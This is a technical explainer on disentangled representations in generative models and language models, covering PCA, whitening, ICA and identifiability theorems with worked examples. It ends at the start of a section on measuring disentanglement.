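# Disentangled representations and whether linear latent bases expose interpretable factors

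## What is a disentangled representation?

A disentangled representation encodes data as a list of numbers, each of which varies with one property of the data and stays the same when other properties change. For example, a portrait's encoding might have one number for the turn of the head, one for the lighting and one for the length of the hair. The idea belongs to representation learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to re-describe images, sounds or text so that later tasks become easier. Ordinary training does not require a neural network's internal representation to be disentangled. Much of the research therefore looks for a change of coordinates, often a simple linear one, that disentangles the representation after training.

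### A face generator and its latent space

A generative model learns from examples to produce new data of the same kind. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual process, in which the model first draws a vector $z$ at random from a distribution $P(z)$, then draws the observation $x$ from a distribution $P(x \mid z)$ that depends on $z$. In a face generator, $x$ is a portrait. A colour portrait 1,000 pixels on a side has three million numbers, while $z$ may have a few hundred. The space of all possible vectors $z$ is the latent space, and every point in it corresponds to a face.

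Faces differ in pose, lighting and hair length, and researchers call each such property a factor of variation. Some test datasets have their factors fixed in advance. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Shapes3D, a set of simple scenes that differ in object size, object shape, object colour, wall colour, floor colour and viewing angle. Photographs have no such list, and their pixels mix the factors. Turning a head changes nearly every pixel of the face, and so does moving the lamp. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) describes a program that must recognise facial expressions, where the person's identity is irrelevant to the task but could well dominate the pixels.

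Several kinds of model have latent spaces, and they come by them differently. An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together: an encoder compresses each image into a short vector, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. In a variational autoencoder (VAE) the encoder outputs a small Gaussian cloud for each image, with a mean and a variance for every coordinate, and the decoder works from a random point in the cloud. Training maximises

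$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second penalises the distance between the image's distribution $q(z \mid x)$ and a fixed distribution $p(z)$, normally a standard Gaussian. Researchers usually use the mean of $q(z \mid x)$ as the image's representation.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns random vectors into images while a second network learns to classify images as real or generated, and each network trains against the other. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced StyleGAN, a face generator that first passes the random vector through a mapping network into an intermediate latent space called W. The distribution of the random vectors is fixed, so each combination of factors must occupy a share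 of their space equal to its share of the training data. If nearly all the long-haired people in the training data face the camera, the space has to warp to leave almost no room for long-haired profiles, and the factors cannot run along separate axes. W need not follow a fixed distribution, so it avoids this constraint. To edit a real photograph, a user first computes the latent vector that reproduces it and then changes that vector. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), a review, calls the first step inversion.

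Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data. They generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps, so they have no single obvious latent vector. Researchers have to choose between the starting noise and the vectors inside the denoising network.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Each of its layers turns the text so far into a vector, the activation at that layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the last step as

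$$P(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{emb}(x)^\top\, \mathrm{unemb}(y)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{emb}(x)$ is the final activation for a text such as "He is the", $\mathrm{unemb}(y)$ is a vector belonging to a candidate next token such as "king", and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Nobody samples activations at random as one samples a GAN's input, but they form a vector space all the same, and a persona or a tone may have a place in it as pose has in a face generator. The formula describes the final layer only, and Lee and colleagues caution against stretching theorems built on it to the layers before.

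### The definition, and what a rotation does to it

A direction is a vector $v$ in latent space. It has two uses: one can read a representation $h$ along it, by computing the weighted sum $v^\top h$, or move the representation along it, by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. A basis is a set of directions from which every vector can be built in exactly one way, and the amounts needed are the vector's coordinates. A network comes with one basis, its individual units. A post-hoc basis is another one, computed from the trained network without retraining it. (Sparse autoencoders, used on language models, go further and learn more directions than there are coordinates.)

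Most of the field starts from an informal definition that goes back to *Representation Learning*, a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012). They observed that the explanatory factors of data tend to change independently of one another, and they wanted features that separate as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. The last condition distinguishes disentangling from invariance. A face recogniser may do well to discard pose, whereas a disentangled representation keeps pose and separates it from the other factors. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) credit the review with the sharper definition that is now standard, that single latent units are sensitive to changes in single factors and relatively invariant to changes in the others. Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) gives a looser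 definition, which requires only that a simple, typically linear, transformation can recover a factor, ideally from only a few elements of the representation.

The gap between those two wordings is wide, and a small calculation exposes it. Suppose a perfect code for faces has one coordinate $p$ for pose and one coordinate $l$ for lighting. Rotate it by 45 degrees:

$$z_1 = \frac{p + l}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{p - l}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

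This change of coordinates loses no information. Pose is now $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and the distance between any two faces is unchanged. But raising $z_1$ by one unit now turns the head by 0.71 and changes the lighting by 0.71, and neither coordinate has a nameable meaning. By the single-unit definition, the code has gone from perfect to useless, although a linear readout works as well as before. Worse, if $p$ and $l$ are independent Gaussians of equal variance, then so are $z_1$ and $z_2$, so the distribution of the codes can't show which version is right. Locatello and colleagues proved more generally that data cannot settle the matter without further assumptions.

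Researchers have not agreed on how to tighten the definition. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) proposed to start from transformations of the world, such as moving an object or recolouring it. Under their definition, a representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each affected by only one kind of transformation. A subspace may have several dimensions, and the definition does not require a particular basis within it. Rotations in three dimensions do not commute, so a turn of the head followed by a nod leaves it in a different position from a nod followed by a turn. Turn, nod and tilt therefore cannot have independent subspaces, and full head pose has to be treated as one multi-dimensional factor. The single number $p$ works only because it represents the left–right turn alone. *Compositional Generalization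 via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) still found no universal consensus on what "disentangled" means.

### Four claims about one direction

Someone who reports that a generator "has a pose direction" may be making any of four claims:

1. Some program can recover pose from the vector.
2. Pose lies along one direction, so that a weighted sum of coordinates is enough to recover it.
3. That direction carries nothing else: the reading does not change when lighting or hair length does.
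4. Moving along that direction changes pose in the output image and leaves everything else alone.

A representation can easily satisfy the first without the second. Suppose a network stores the angle $\theta$ of a head that can turn through a full circle as the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The pair determines the angle, but for any weighted sum of the two numbers, almost every angle gives the same value as some other angle, so no single direction determines the pose.

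Even when everything is linear, one of the last two claims can hold without the other, because the best direction for measuring a factor can be a poor one for editing it. Suppose a network stores pose along $(1, 0)$ and lighting along $(1, 1)$, so that $h = (p + l,\; l)$, and suppose the generator renders both faithfully. Moving $h$ along $(1, 0)$ changes only pose, but reading along $(1, 0)$ gives $p + l$, which includes lighting. Reading along $(1, -1)$ isolates pose, since $(p + l) - l = p$. However, a step of $(1, -1)$ raises pose by two units and lowers lighting by one.

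Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give the general reason in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If we rewrite every activation as $h' = Ah$ for an invertible matrix $A$, a displacement becomes $v' = Av$, while a linear readout (a "probe") has to become $w' = A^{-\top} w$ to produce the same outputs. These two rules are the same when $A$ is a rotation but differ when it stretches or skews the space. People presumably swap displacements and probes so freely because both are stored as arrays of the same length. Lee and colleagues report a similar distinction in work on language models, where Park and colleagues make three separate statements about a concept such as gender: that pairs like "king" and "queen" share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a steering vector can modify it. Park and colleagues showed that the three agree under a suitable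 choice of inner product (the rule that fixes lengths and angles), which implies that they need not agree under the ordinary one.

Only the claim about moving concerns how the model uses its representation. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) bases its definition entirely on this claim, requiring that varying one learned factor change the decoded output exactly as varying the corresponding true factor would. The usual test is a latent traversal. Burgess and colleagues encode a seed image, vary one coordinate from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and inspect the decoded images. A probe cannot replace this test because a network can hold information that its later layers never use.

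The names used in the literature for some of these distinctions can mislead. Higgins and colleagues list modularity (each coordinate encodes at most one factor), compactness (each factor occupies a single coordinate) and explicitness (a linear transformation recovers all the factors). Other papers, including *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), call the same three properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, though informativeness does not necessarily require a linear readout. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020), a study of StyleGAN's successor, calls a representation perfectly disentangled only if it is both modular and compact. Higgins and colleagues found agreement only on modularity. Researchers disagree about whether a factor may spread over several coordinates, so the scores they use to grade representations also differ.

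### PCA, whitening and ICA

Three classical linear methods supply most of the post-hoc bases, or a step on the way to them. Principal component analysis (PCA) begins with the covariance matrix of $n$ vectors $x_i$ with mean $\bar{x}$ and finds its eigenvectors:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top, \qquad C v_k = \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$$

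The directions $v_k$ are orthogonal, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along $v_k$. The first, PC1, is the direction of greatest variance. PCA is designed for compression, and no other choice of $k$ directions gives a lower squared reconstruction error than the first $k$ components. Bengio and colleagues point out that a basic linear autoencoder learns essentially the same representation.

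That aim does not refer to factors, so PCA finds them only under some conditions. If pose has variance 4 and lighting has variance 1 in the rotated code, the covariance matrix of $(z_1, z_2)$ has 2.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it. Its eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and its eigenvectors are exactly the pose and lighting directions, so PCA undoes the rotation. With equal variances, the matrix is a multiple of the identity and every direction is an eigenvector, so PCA cannot single out the factor directions. In the skewed code $(p + l,\; l)$, with both factors independent and of variance 1, the coordinate along PC1 is roughly $0.85p + 1.38l$. PCA mixes the factors here because its directions must be orthogonal, and the code's factor directions are not. The units matter too. Yao and colleagues note that PCA needs an inner product to rank directions by variance. Stretching the lighting axis of the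 original code threefold raises its variance from 1 to 9 and makes lighting PC1 instead of pose, though the code holds the same information as before.

Whitening removes differences of scale altogether. With the eigenvectors as the columns of $V$ and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of $\Lambda$, it computes

$$y = \Lambda^{-1/2} V^\top (x - \bar{x}), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(y) = I.$$

After whitening, every direction has variance one and no two coordinates correlate. The same is true after any further rotation $R$, since $R I R^\top = I$. Whitening therefore doesn't determine the rotation, and whether the coordinates have meanings depends on that rotation, so whitening is a preparation for other methods.

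Determining that rotation requires a stronger condition than zero correlation. Two quantities are uncorrelated if no straight-line prediction of one from the other is better than guessing the average. They are independent if knowing one reveals nothing about the other. For example, let $u$ be the turn of a head, spread evenly from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and let $u^2$ measure how much of the far cheek is hidden. Their covariance is $\mathbb{E}[u^3] = 0$, so they are uncorrelated, but they are not independent because $u$ determines $u^2$.

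Independent component analysis (ICA) exploits the difference. It assumes that the data arose as a linear mixture $x = As$ of sources $s$ that are statistically independent and non-Gaussian, and it seeks an unmixing matrix $W$ such that

$$\hat{s} = Wx, \qquad p(\hat{s}) = \prod_i p(\hat{s}_i).$$

Suppose pose and lighting vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Their joint distribution fills a square, which the 45-degree rotation turns into a diamond. The rotated coordinates are uncorrelated, so PCA and whitening have no correlation left to remove. But the coordinates are still dependent, because $z_2$ must be zero when $z_1$ is at its maximum. ICA rotates the diamond until this dependence disappears, which recovers the two factors up to their order, sign and scale. If the factors are Gaussian with equal variance, rotation doesn't change their joint distribution, so ICA fails as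 well.

Its two assumptions, that the factors are independent and that they relate linearly to the data, are strong ones for photographs. Factors can depend on one another, as in Wang and colleagues' example of a swinging pendulum, where the pendulum's angle and the light's position together determine the shadow. Bengio and colleagues also doubted that a linear transformation could adequately relate the independent factors of complex real-world data to the data themselves. Applying ICA or PCA to a network's latent vectors instead of pixels addresses that doubt only if training has already made the factors vary linearly in the latent space. The paper that introduced StyleGAN conjectured that training does this in the latent space W, on the grounds that realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled representation.

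## Can data alone reveal the true factors?

Data alone can reveal the true factors in some cases, and researchers study which ones using the theory of identifiability. A model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters fits a given distribution of data, so that unlimited data would determine the parameters. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The frequency of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so no number of draws can distinguish a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. Factors of variation raise the same problem because an ordinary image dataset doesn't include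 the factor values that produced the images. The problem has a nearly complete solution if the factors mix linearly, but none without further assumptions if they can mix in any smooth way.

### Two factors in a linear mixture

Take two independent factors $s_1$ and $s_2$, each with variance 1, and suppose that a network stores them as

$$x_1 = s_1 + 0.6\,s_2, \qquad x_2 = 0.8\,s_2.$$

The factor $s_1$ lies along $(1, 0)$ and $s_2$ along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both directions have length one, and they meet at about 53 degrees. The covariance matrix of the stored vectors is

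$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4 and eigenvectors $(2, 1)/\sqrt5$ and $(-1, 2)/\sqrt5$. The coordinates along those eigenvectors are

$$\frac{2x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt5} = \frac{2}{\sqrt5}\,(s_1 + s_2), \qquad \frac{-x_1 + 2x_2}{\sqrt5} = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\,(s_2 - s_1).$$

PC1 carries 80% of the variance, and both components contain the two factors in equal amounts. More data would not help, because this is the exact covariance, not an estimate. PC1 bisects the angle between the two factor directions whenever the factors are uncorrelated with equal variance and their directions have equal length and meet at an acute angle. PCA therefore mixes the factors equally even when that angle is 89 degrees.

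When the two directions are exactly 90 degrees apart, PCA does not determine unique axes. If the angle between the directions has cosine $c$, the eigenvalues are $1 + c$ and $1 - c$. They are equal at a right angle, so the axes a program returns depend on its numerical routine and on sampling noise. Beyond 90 degrees, PC1 switches from $s_1 + s_2$ to $s_1 - s_2$. Two codes with angles of 89 and 91 degrees therefore have first components almost at right angles to each other.

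Variances are rarely exactly equal in measured data, but nearly equal variances cause similar problems. Ten thousand samples of two independent factors with variance near 1 typically show a covariance of around 0.01 by chance. If the factors lie along perpendicular axes and their measured variances are 1.01 and 1.00, that covariance turns PC1 32 degrees away from the axis it should match. In the extreme case of a GAN's input, the random vectors usually come from a standard Gaussian, whose covariance is the identity, so their principal components are arbitrary.

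Whitening turns the mixed data into $y_1 = (s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $y_2 = (s_2 - s_1)/\sqrt2$, which is the original pair of factors rotated by 45 degrees. ICA can find the missing rotation by looking for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, this works because a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves. One gauge of the departure is excess kurtosis, which for a variable $y$ with mean zero and variance one is $\kappa(y) = \mathbb{E}[y^4] - 3$. It is zero for a Gaussian, and for independent factors it obeys

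$$\kappa(\cos\theta\, s_1 + \sin\theta\, s_2) = \cos^4\!\theta\;\kappa(s_1) + \sin^4\!\theta\;\kappa(s_2).$$

Uniform factors have an excess kurtosis of −1.2. The value is −0.6 along the whitened coordinates, which are at 45 degrees to the factors, and reaches −1.2 only along the factors. If $s_2$ is Gaussian, the formula becomes $-1.2\cos^4\theta$, which is still largest in magnitude along $s_1$, and the perpendicular direction then gives $s_2$. If both are Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is zero at every angle, and no other statistic would help, since rotation leaves the whole distribution unchanged. Kurtosis is used only for convenience. Forré (2026) points out in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that the theory requires the factors to be non-Gaussian, and non-Gaussian factors can have an excess kurtosis of zero.

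The general theorem allows at most one Gaussian factor, and its proof turns on an eigenvalue tie. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short version for smooth densities. After whitening, any remaining mixing is an orthogonal matrix $A$. Suppose the mixed coordinates are independent, as the factors are. The logarithm of their joint density is then a sum of functions of one coordinate each, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. Written out, this means that

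$$A^\top\, \mathrm{diag}(d_1, \dots, d_n)\, A \;\text{ is diagonal},$$

where $d_i$ is the second derivative of the log density of factor $i$ at some point. For a non-Gaussian factor, $d_i$ varies from point to point, so one can choose a point where all the $d_i$ differ. The eigenvectors are then unique up to order and sign, and $A$ can do no more than reorder the factors and flip their signs. For Gaussians of equal variance the $d_i$ are all the same constant, and every rotation satisfies the equation.

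Forré shows that the remaining ambiguities, which also include scale and a constant offset, are inherent in the model, regardless of the algorithm. Because the order and scale are arbitrary, ICA has no counterpart to PC1. The factors remain identifiable even under added Gaussian noise of unknown covariance, as long as the mixing matrix has full column rank and no factor can be split into an independent Gaussian part and a remainder.

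### Independence is too weak once the mixing can bend

Image generators are not linear, so the natural extension of ICA assumes that $x = f(s)$, where the factors $s$ are independent and $f$ is smooth and invertible. It then looks for independent coordinates of $x$. Such coordinates always exist, but there are far too many sets of them to tell which one corresponds to $s$.

Height and weight are correlated in a population. If we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height, the new variable is independent of height, because the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height. We could instead keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight. This gives a different independent pair, and nothing in the data shows which pair is right. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the construction to Darmois in 1952. They add that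 one can start with any smooth mixture of height and weight instead of either alone, and then reshape each result to have any distribution. A wrong answer can then match the true factors' distributions exactly, so assuming that the factors are non-Gaussian no longer helps. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes the version for many variables, which takes one conditional percentile after another and gives a different solution for each order of the variables. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions unless one restricts the mixing functions.

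The theorem of Locatello and colleagues puts this result in terms of disentanglement. Let $z$ have $d > 1$ coordinates with a density that factorises, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ from the support of $z$ onto itself such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

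The derivative condition means that $z$ and $f(z)$ are completely entangled, since a small change in any coordinate of one changes every coordinate of the other. Three steps construct such a map:

1. Replace each coordinate with its percentile, and each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian. This turns $z$ into a vector of independent standard Gaussians.
2. Rotate the vector by an orthogonal matrix $R$ that has no zero entries. The distribution stays the same.
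3. Undo step 1, which restores the original distribution of each coordinate.

By the chain rule, the derivative of $f_i$ with respect to $u_j$ is $R_{ij}$ multiplied by positive factors, so it is not zero. Infinitely many matrices $R$ are suitable, and they give infinitely many maps.

For example, if pose and lighting are independent and uniform from 0 to 1, a portrait with pose 0.90 and lighting 0.50 has corresponding Gaussian values of 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation gives 0.91 and 0.91, which step 3 turns into 0.82 and 0.82. Raising the lighting to 0.60 without changing the pose gives 0.86 and 0.77, so a change in lighting alone changes both coordinates. Over the whole dataset, however, the new coordinates are independent and uniform, just like pose and lighting.

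So for every generative model with latent vector $z$, there is another with latent vector $f(z)$ that produces exactly the same distribution of images. A learning method that has only the images must return the same representation for both. If that representation is disentangled with respect to one model, it is entangled with respect to the other.

The theorem applies to factorised distributions of $z$, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for other distributions. It assumes that the method has only unlabelled, unordered samples, and it places no restriction on the function that turns $z$ into images. This lack of restriction is why it does not contradict linear ICA. For uniform factors, $f$ is nonlinear, so the twin of a linear model is also nonlinear, and someone who knows that the mixing is linear can discard it. For Gaussian factors of equal variance, the first and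 third steps only shift and rescale, so $f$ is an ordinary rotation and the twin stays linear. The theorem establishes that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data, but not that disentangling must fail on any particular dataset. Photographs may well have structure that rules out the twins, and Locatello and colleagues later tested this possibility in a large experiment. Every positive result below adds an assumption that excludes the twins.

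### Extra information about the examples

One remedy is to record an auxiliary variable for each example. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) mentions an environment index, a time stamp and a class label as possible choices. The factors must be independent once the variable's value is known, and their distributions must change with that value.

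To see why this helps, suppose portraits come from several photographic studios, which differ in how much the pose and the lighting vary. Following the proof sketch of Hyvärinen and colleagues, let the density of factor $i$ in studio $k$ be proportional to

$$r_i(s_i)\; e^{\,w_{ki}\, q_i(s_i)},$$

where $r_i$ and $q_i$ are fixed functions ($q_i$ might be $s_i^2$) and only the number $w_{ki}$ differs between studios. The log density of an image is the sum of the factors' log densities plus a term for the way the unknown function $f$ stretches and squeezes volume. That extra term makes the nonlinear problem hard, but it is the same in every studio. Subtracting the log density in studio 0 therefore removes it:

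$$\log p_k(x) - \log p_0(x) = \sum_i (w_{ki} - w_{0i})\, q_i(s_i) + \text{constant}.$$

The left side depends only on the data, so any two models that fit the data must give the same right side. With enough studios that differ in enough ways, the two models' values of $q_i(s_i)$ can differ only by a linear transformation and an offset. This leaves a linear problem, which ICA can solve.

Hyvärinen and colleagues consider the 2020 results of Khemakhem and others the strongest of this kind. These results require a record of the variable, more studios than factors, and studios that affect the factors in sufficiently different ways. Even then, each factor is recovered only up to the function $q_i$. If $q_i(s_i) = s_i^2$, a head turned 30 degrees to the left has the same code as one turned 30 degrees to the right. Video can replace labels. If each factor depends on its own past and the factors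 are independent of one another across all time lags, every lag adds a constraint, and theorems show that the factors can be recovered up to a monotonic rescaling of each.

Interventions are another source of information. In causal representation learning, the factors may influence one another, and some of the data come from environments where someone has changed how particular factors arise. The usual theorems for nonlinear mixing require that each intervention change exactly one factor and cut it off from its causes, that every factor have matched pairs of interventions, and that the number of factors be known. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) relaxes most of these requirements in exchange for a weaker result, the recovery of a block of factors. The estimated block is an invertible function of the true block and contains nothing from the factors outside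 it, but the factors within the block may remain mixed in any way.

Their theorem compares gradients of log densities. When someone intervenes on a factor, the gradient changes only in the coordinates of that factor and its direct causes. The block of factors intervened on must therefore contain all the direct causes of its members. Suppose age influences how grey a person's hair is. Interventions on age alone, or on age and greyness together, satisfy this condition. Interventions on greyness alone do not, because age lies outside the block. Together, the gradient changes must also span the block, which requires at least as many environments as the block has factors. The theorem still assumes independent samples and a known number of factors, and it requires perfect reconstruction.

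Acartürk and colleagues tested the approach on rendered images of a six-jointed robot arm seen from two cameras. When the data met all of the usual assumptions, a method trained without joint labels recovered the six angles with mean squared errors between 0.015 and 0.217 square radians, or typical errors of about 7 degrees for the best joint and 27 for the worst. They used a separate set of 1,000 samples to calibrate the scale of each coordinate. The results were close to those of a supervised method trained on about 6,500 labelled poses for some joints and clearly worse for others. The researchers then used videos in which the arm moved continuously and other joints moved along with the intended one, so the theorem no longer applied. With a 32-number representation, the designated block explained 61% of the variance in the joint angles, compared with 23% without the term that encourages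 block structure. The video result is encouraging for the training method but doesn't confirm the theorem.

### Restrictions on how factors change the image

Without labels or interventions, one can restrict the function that turns factors into images. The restriction usually concerns its Jacobian, whose $i$-th column gives the change in every pixel for a small change in factor $i$. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require the columns to be orthogonal at every point:

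$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \qquad \text{for all } i \neq j.$$

One result adds the technical condition that any interaction between factors must already show up when the factors vary one at a time. If the factors are also independent and at most one is Gaussian, they are identifiable up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. A second result replaces independence with the requirement that every combination of factor values be possible, however rare, after a suitable rescaling of each factor.

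Orthogonality alone would not be enough to identify the true factors. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a rectangular field. Its position can be described by two perpendicular distances or by a radius and an angle, and both descriptions satisfy the orthogonality condition. But the two distances can combine freely, whereas the largest radii occur only towards the corners and so only at certain angles. Requiring the factors to combine freely therefore selects the distances. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, the same requirement would select radius and angle, so the "true" factors depend on the range of situations in the data as well as on what changes in them.

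To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 invertible networks on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Unconstrained networks fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. Networks with a penalty for non-orthogonal Jacobian columns often came close to full recovery, even when the factors depended on one another. The researchers also propose that VAEs partly succeed because they normally encode each image as a probability distribution with uncorrelated coordinates, which pushes the decoder towards an orthogonal Jacobian. When they replaced these distributions with more flexible ones, disentanglement scores fell on both image datasets tested.

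They present their results as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The results conflict with that claim less than this suggests, because Locatello and colleagues ruled out success only for arbitrary generative models and called for assumptions of the kind made here, that the Jacobian is orthogonal. Photographs may not satisfy this assumption. Opening the mouth and recolouring the background change different pixels, so the corresponding columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal. Turning the head and moving the lamp both change the pixels of the face, so their columns are orthogonal only if the products of those changes sum to zero across the pixels. Enforcing orthogonality in large models also remains an open problem.

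A stricter assumption is that the generator preserves distances, so that equal steps in the factors produce equally large changes in the image. If the factor space and the data space have the same number of dimensions, such a generator cannot be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and colleagues show, as a corollary of Liouville's theorem on angle-preserving maps, that it must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift. But an image has far more pixels than factors, and a low-dimensional space can curve inside a larger one without stretching, like a sheet of paper rolled into a tube. For example, when a white square slides across a black image, each small step turns one thin strip of pixels white and another black, and the strips have the same area wherever the square is. Position therefore satisfies the assumption, up to a constant scale. If the square can also grow, the same step changes more pixels when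 the square is large, and the generator preserves distances only approximately.

### The same answer every time, or the right one

Approximate preservation of distances is the basis of three theorems by Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. They begin by separating two properties that earlier work tended to run together. Let $f_\theta$ and $f_{\theta'}$ be the representations from two trainings of the same model, both of which reach the lowest possible loss. The representation is statistically identifiable, up to a class $\mathcal{H}$ of simple transformations and an error $\epsilon$, if for every such pair

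$$\|f_\theta - h \circ f_{\theta'}\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for some } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

It is structurally identifiable if the same condition holds with the true factors $u$ in place of the second training, so that $\|h \circ f_\theta - u\| \le \epsilon$. The norm measures the largest error over essentially all the data, not the average.

In the two-factor example, PCA gives a reproducible result that doesn't match the factors. Its eigenvalues, 1.6 and 0.4, are far apart, so every large sample gives the same two components up to sign, and both components mix the two factors. Results that do match the true factors are always reproducible, because two trainings that both match the truth up to a simple transformation must also match each other.

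**Theorem 1** concerns the inner layers of a network. Split the network into an encoder $f$, which computes the representation, and a decoder $g$, which maps the representation to the output. Assume that training always leads to the same input–output function, as it does when the loss is squared error and the network learns the best possible prediction. Assume also that $g$ never stretches or shrinks small distances by more than a factor of $1 + L$. Then the representation is statistically identifiable up to rotations, reflections and shifts, with error

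$$\epsilon = c_D \sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta,$$

where $c_D$ and $\Delta$ are constants that do not depend on the model. The reason is roughly that two trainings with the same output have representations related by one decoder followed by the inverse of the other. If both decoders nearly preserve distances, so does the combination, which must then be close to a rigid motion. The bound loosens quickly, though. The square root is 0.14 for a distortion of 1%, 0.46 for 10% and 1.73 for 100%.

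The theorem applies to autoencoders, image classifiers and the inner layers of language models. For the final activation of a language model, Nelson and colleagues cite an earlier result by Roeder and others, which guarantees the representation only up to an invertible linear transformation. If the representations from two training runs differ only by a rotation, PCA finds the same components in both, provided no eigenvalues tie, because a rotation preserves all variances. But a general linear transformation can stretch some directions more than others, so PC1 from one run may not correspond to any principal component from the other.

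Theorem 2 adds ICA. If a representation is statistically identifiable up to linear transformations with error $\epsilon$, then whitening followed by ICA makes it identifiable up to the order and signs of the coordinates, with error $K\epsilon + K'\epsilon^2$. Whitening reduces the unknown linear transformation to a rotation, and ICA removes the rotation. The constants depend on the eigenvalues of the representation's covariance matrix and on the measure of non-Gaussianity that ICA uses. The eigenvalues presumably matter because whitening magnifies errors along directions of low variance. The theorem does not assume that true independent factors exist, and it guarantees only that the coordinates will be nearly the same after every training run. In the paper's experiments with real models, ICA removed only part of the mismatch.

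Theorem 3 relates a model's representation to the true factors, but it requires assumptions about the world as well as the model. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian. The process that turns them into data must be smooth and invertible, and it must distort small distances by no more than a factor of $1 + \delta$. The model must be an autoencoder that reconstructs its data perfectly, with a decoder that also limits distortion. Its representation then matches the true factors up to a rigid motion and, after ICA, up to order and sign. The error depends on $\delta$, the decoder's distortion, and constants from ICA.

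### Which assumptions can one check?

Anyone with a trained model can test many of the assumptions about the model itself. Eigenvalue ties are the easiest to detect, by computing PCA on two random halves of the data and checking whether the directions agree. For ICA, one can check whether the recovered coordinates are non-Gaussian and whether they are still dependent. ICA always returns coordinates, but any remaining dependence is evidence that the representation is not a linear mixture of independent factors. Finding no dependence is much weaker evidence that it is such a mixture, because the percentile construction also gives independent coordinates.

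Researchers can test statistical identifiability directly by retraining the model from a different random start, finding the rotation or reordering that best aligns the two representations, and measuring the remaining difference. This takes little compute for a small autoencoder but a great deal for a large language model, and someone with only the weights of one released model cannot do it.

The decoder's Jacobian $J$ can also be measured at any chosen point, where $J^\top J$ shows whether the columns of $J$ are orthogonal and how much the decoder stretches each direction. But the theorems require a bound that holds everywhere, and sampling points can reveal a violation, not rule one out. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their distance condition is difficult to test, and rely partly on evidence that common regularisation methods push networks towards it. Reconstruction error is easy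 to measure, but it is never exactly zero, so real autoencoders do not strictly meet the conditions of Theorem 3.

Assumptions about the process behind the data are harder to check, because they concern factors that nobody has observed. Datasets such as Shapes3D are an exception, since their makers chose the factors and can make every combination occur equally often. In a robot laboratory, sensors can show whether an intervention moved only the intended joint. For a collection of photographs, the best available test is to label a few suspected factors by hand, then look for correlations and missing combinations among them. For example, if the collection contains no long-haired people in profile, the assumption that all combinations are possible is in doubt. The test cannot rule out similar gaps involving factors that nobody labeled.

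## How is disentanglement measured?

Researchers measure disentanglement by comparing a model's coordinates with factors whose values they already know, usually because a program generated the images from a list of settings. Most metrics give a score between 0 and 1. Because they measure different properties, the same representation can score close to 1 on one metric and 0 on another.

### Datasets with known factors

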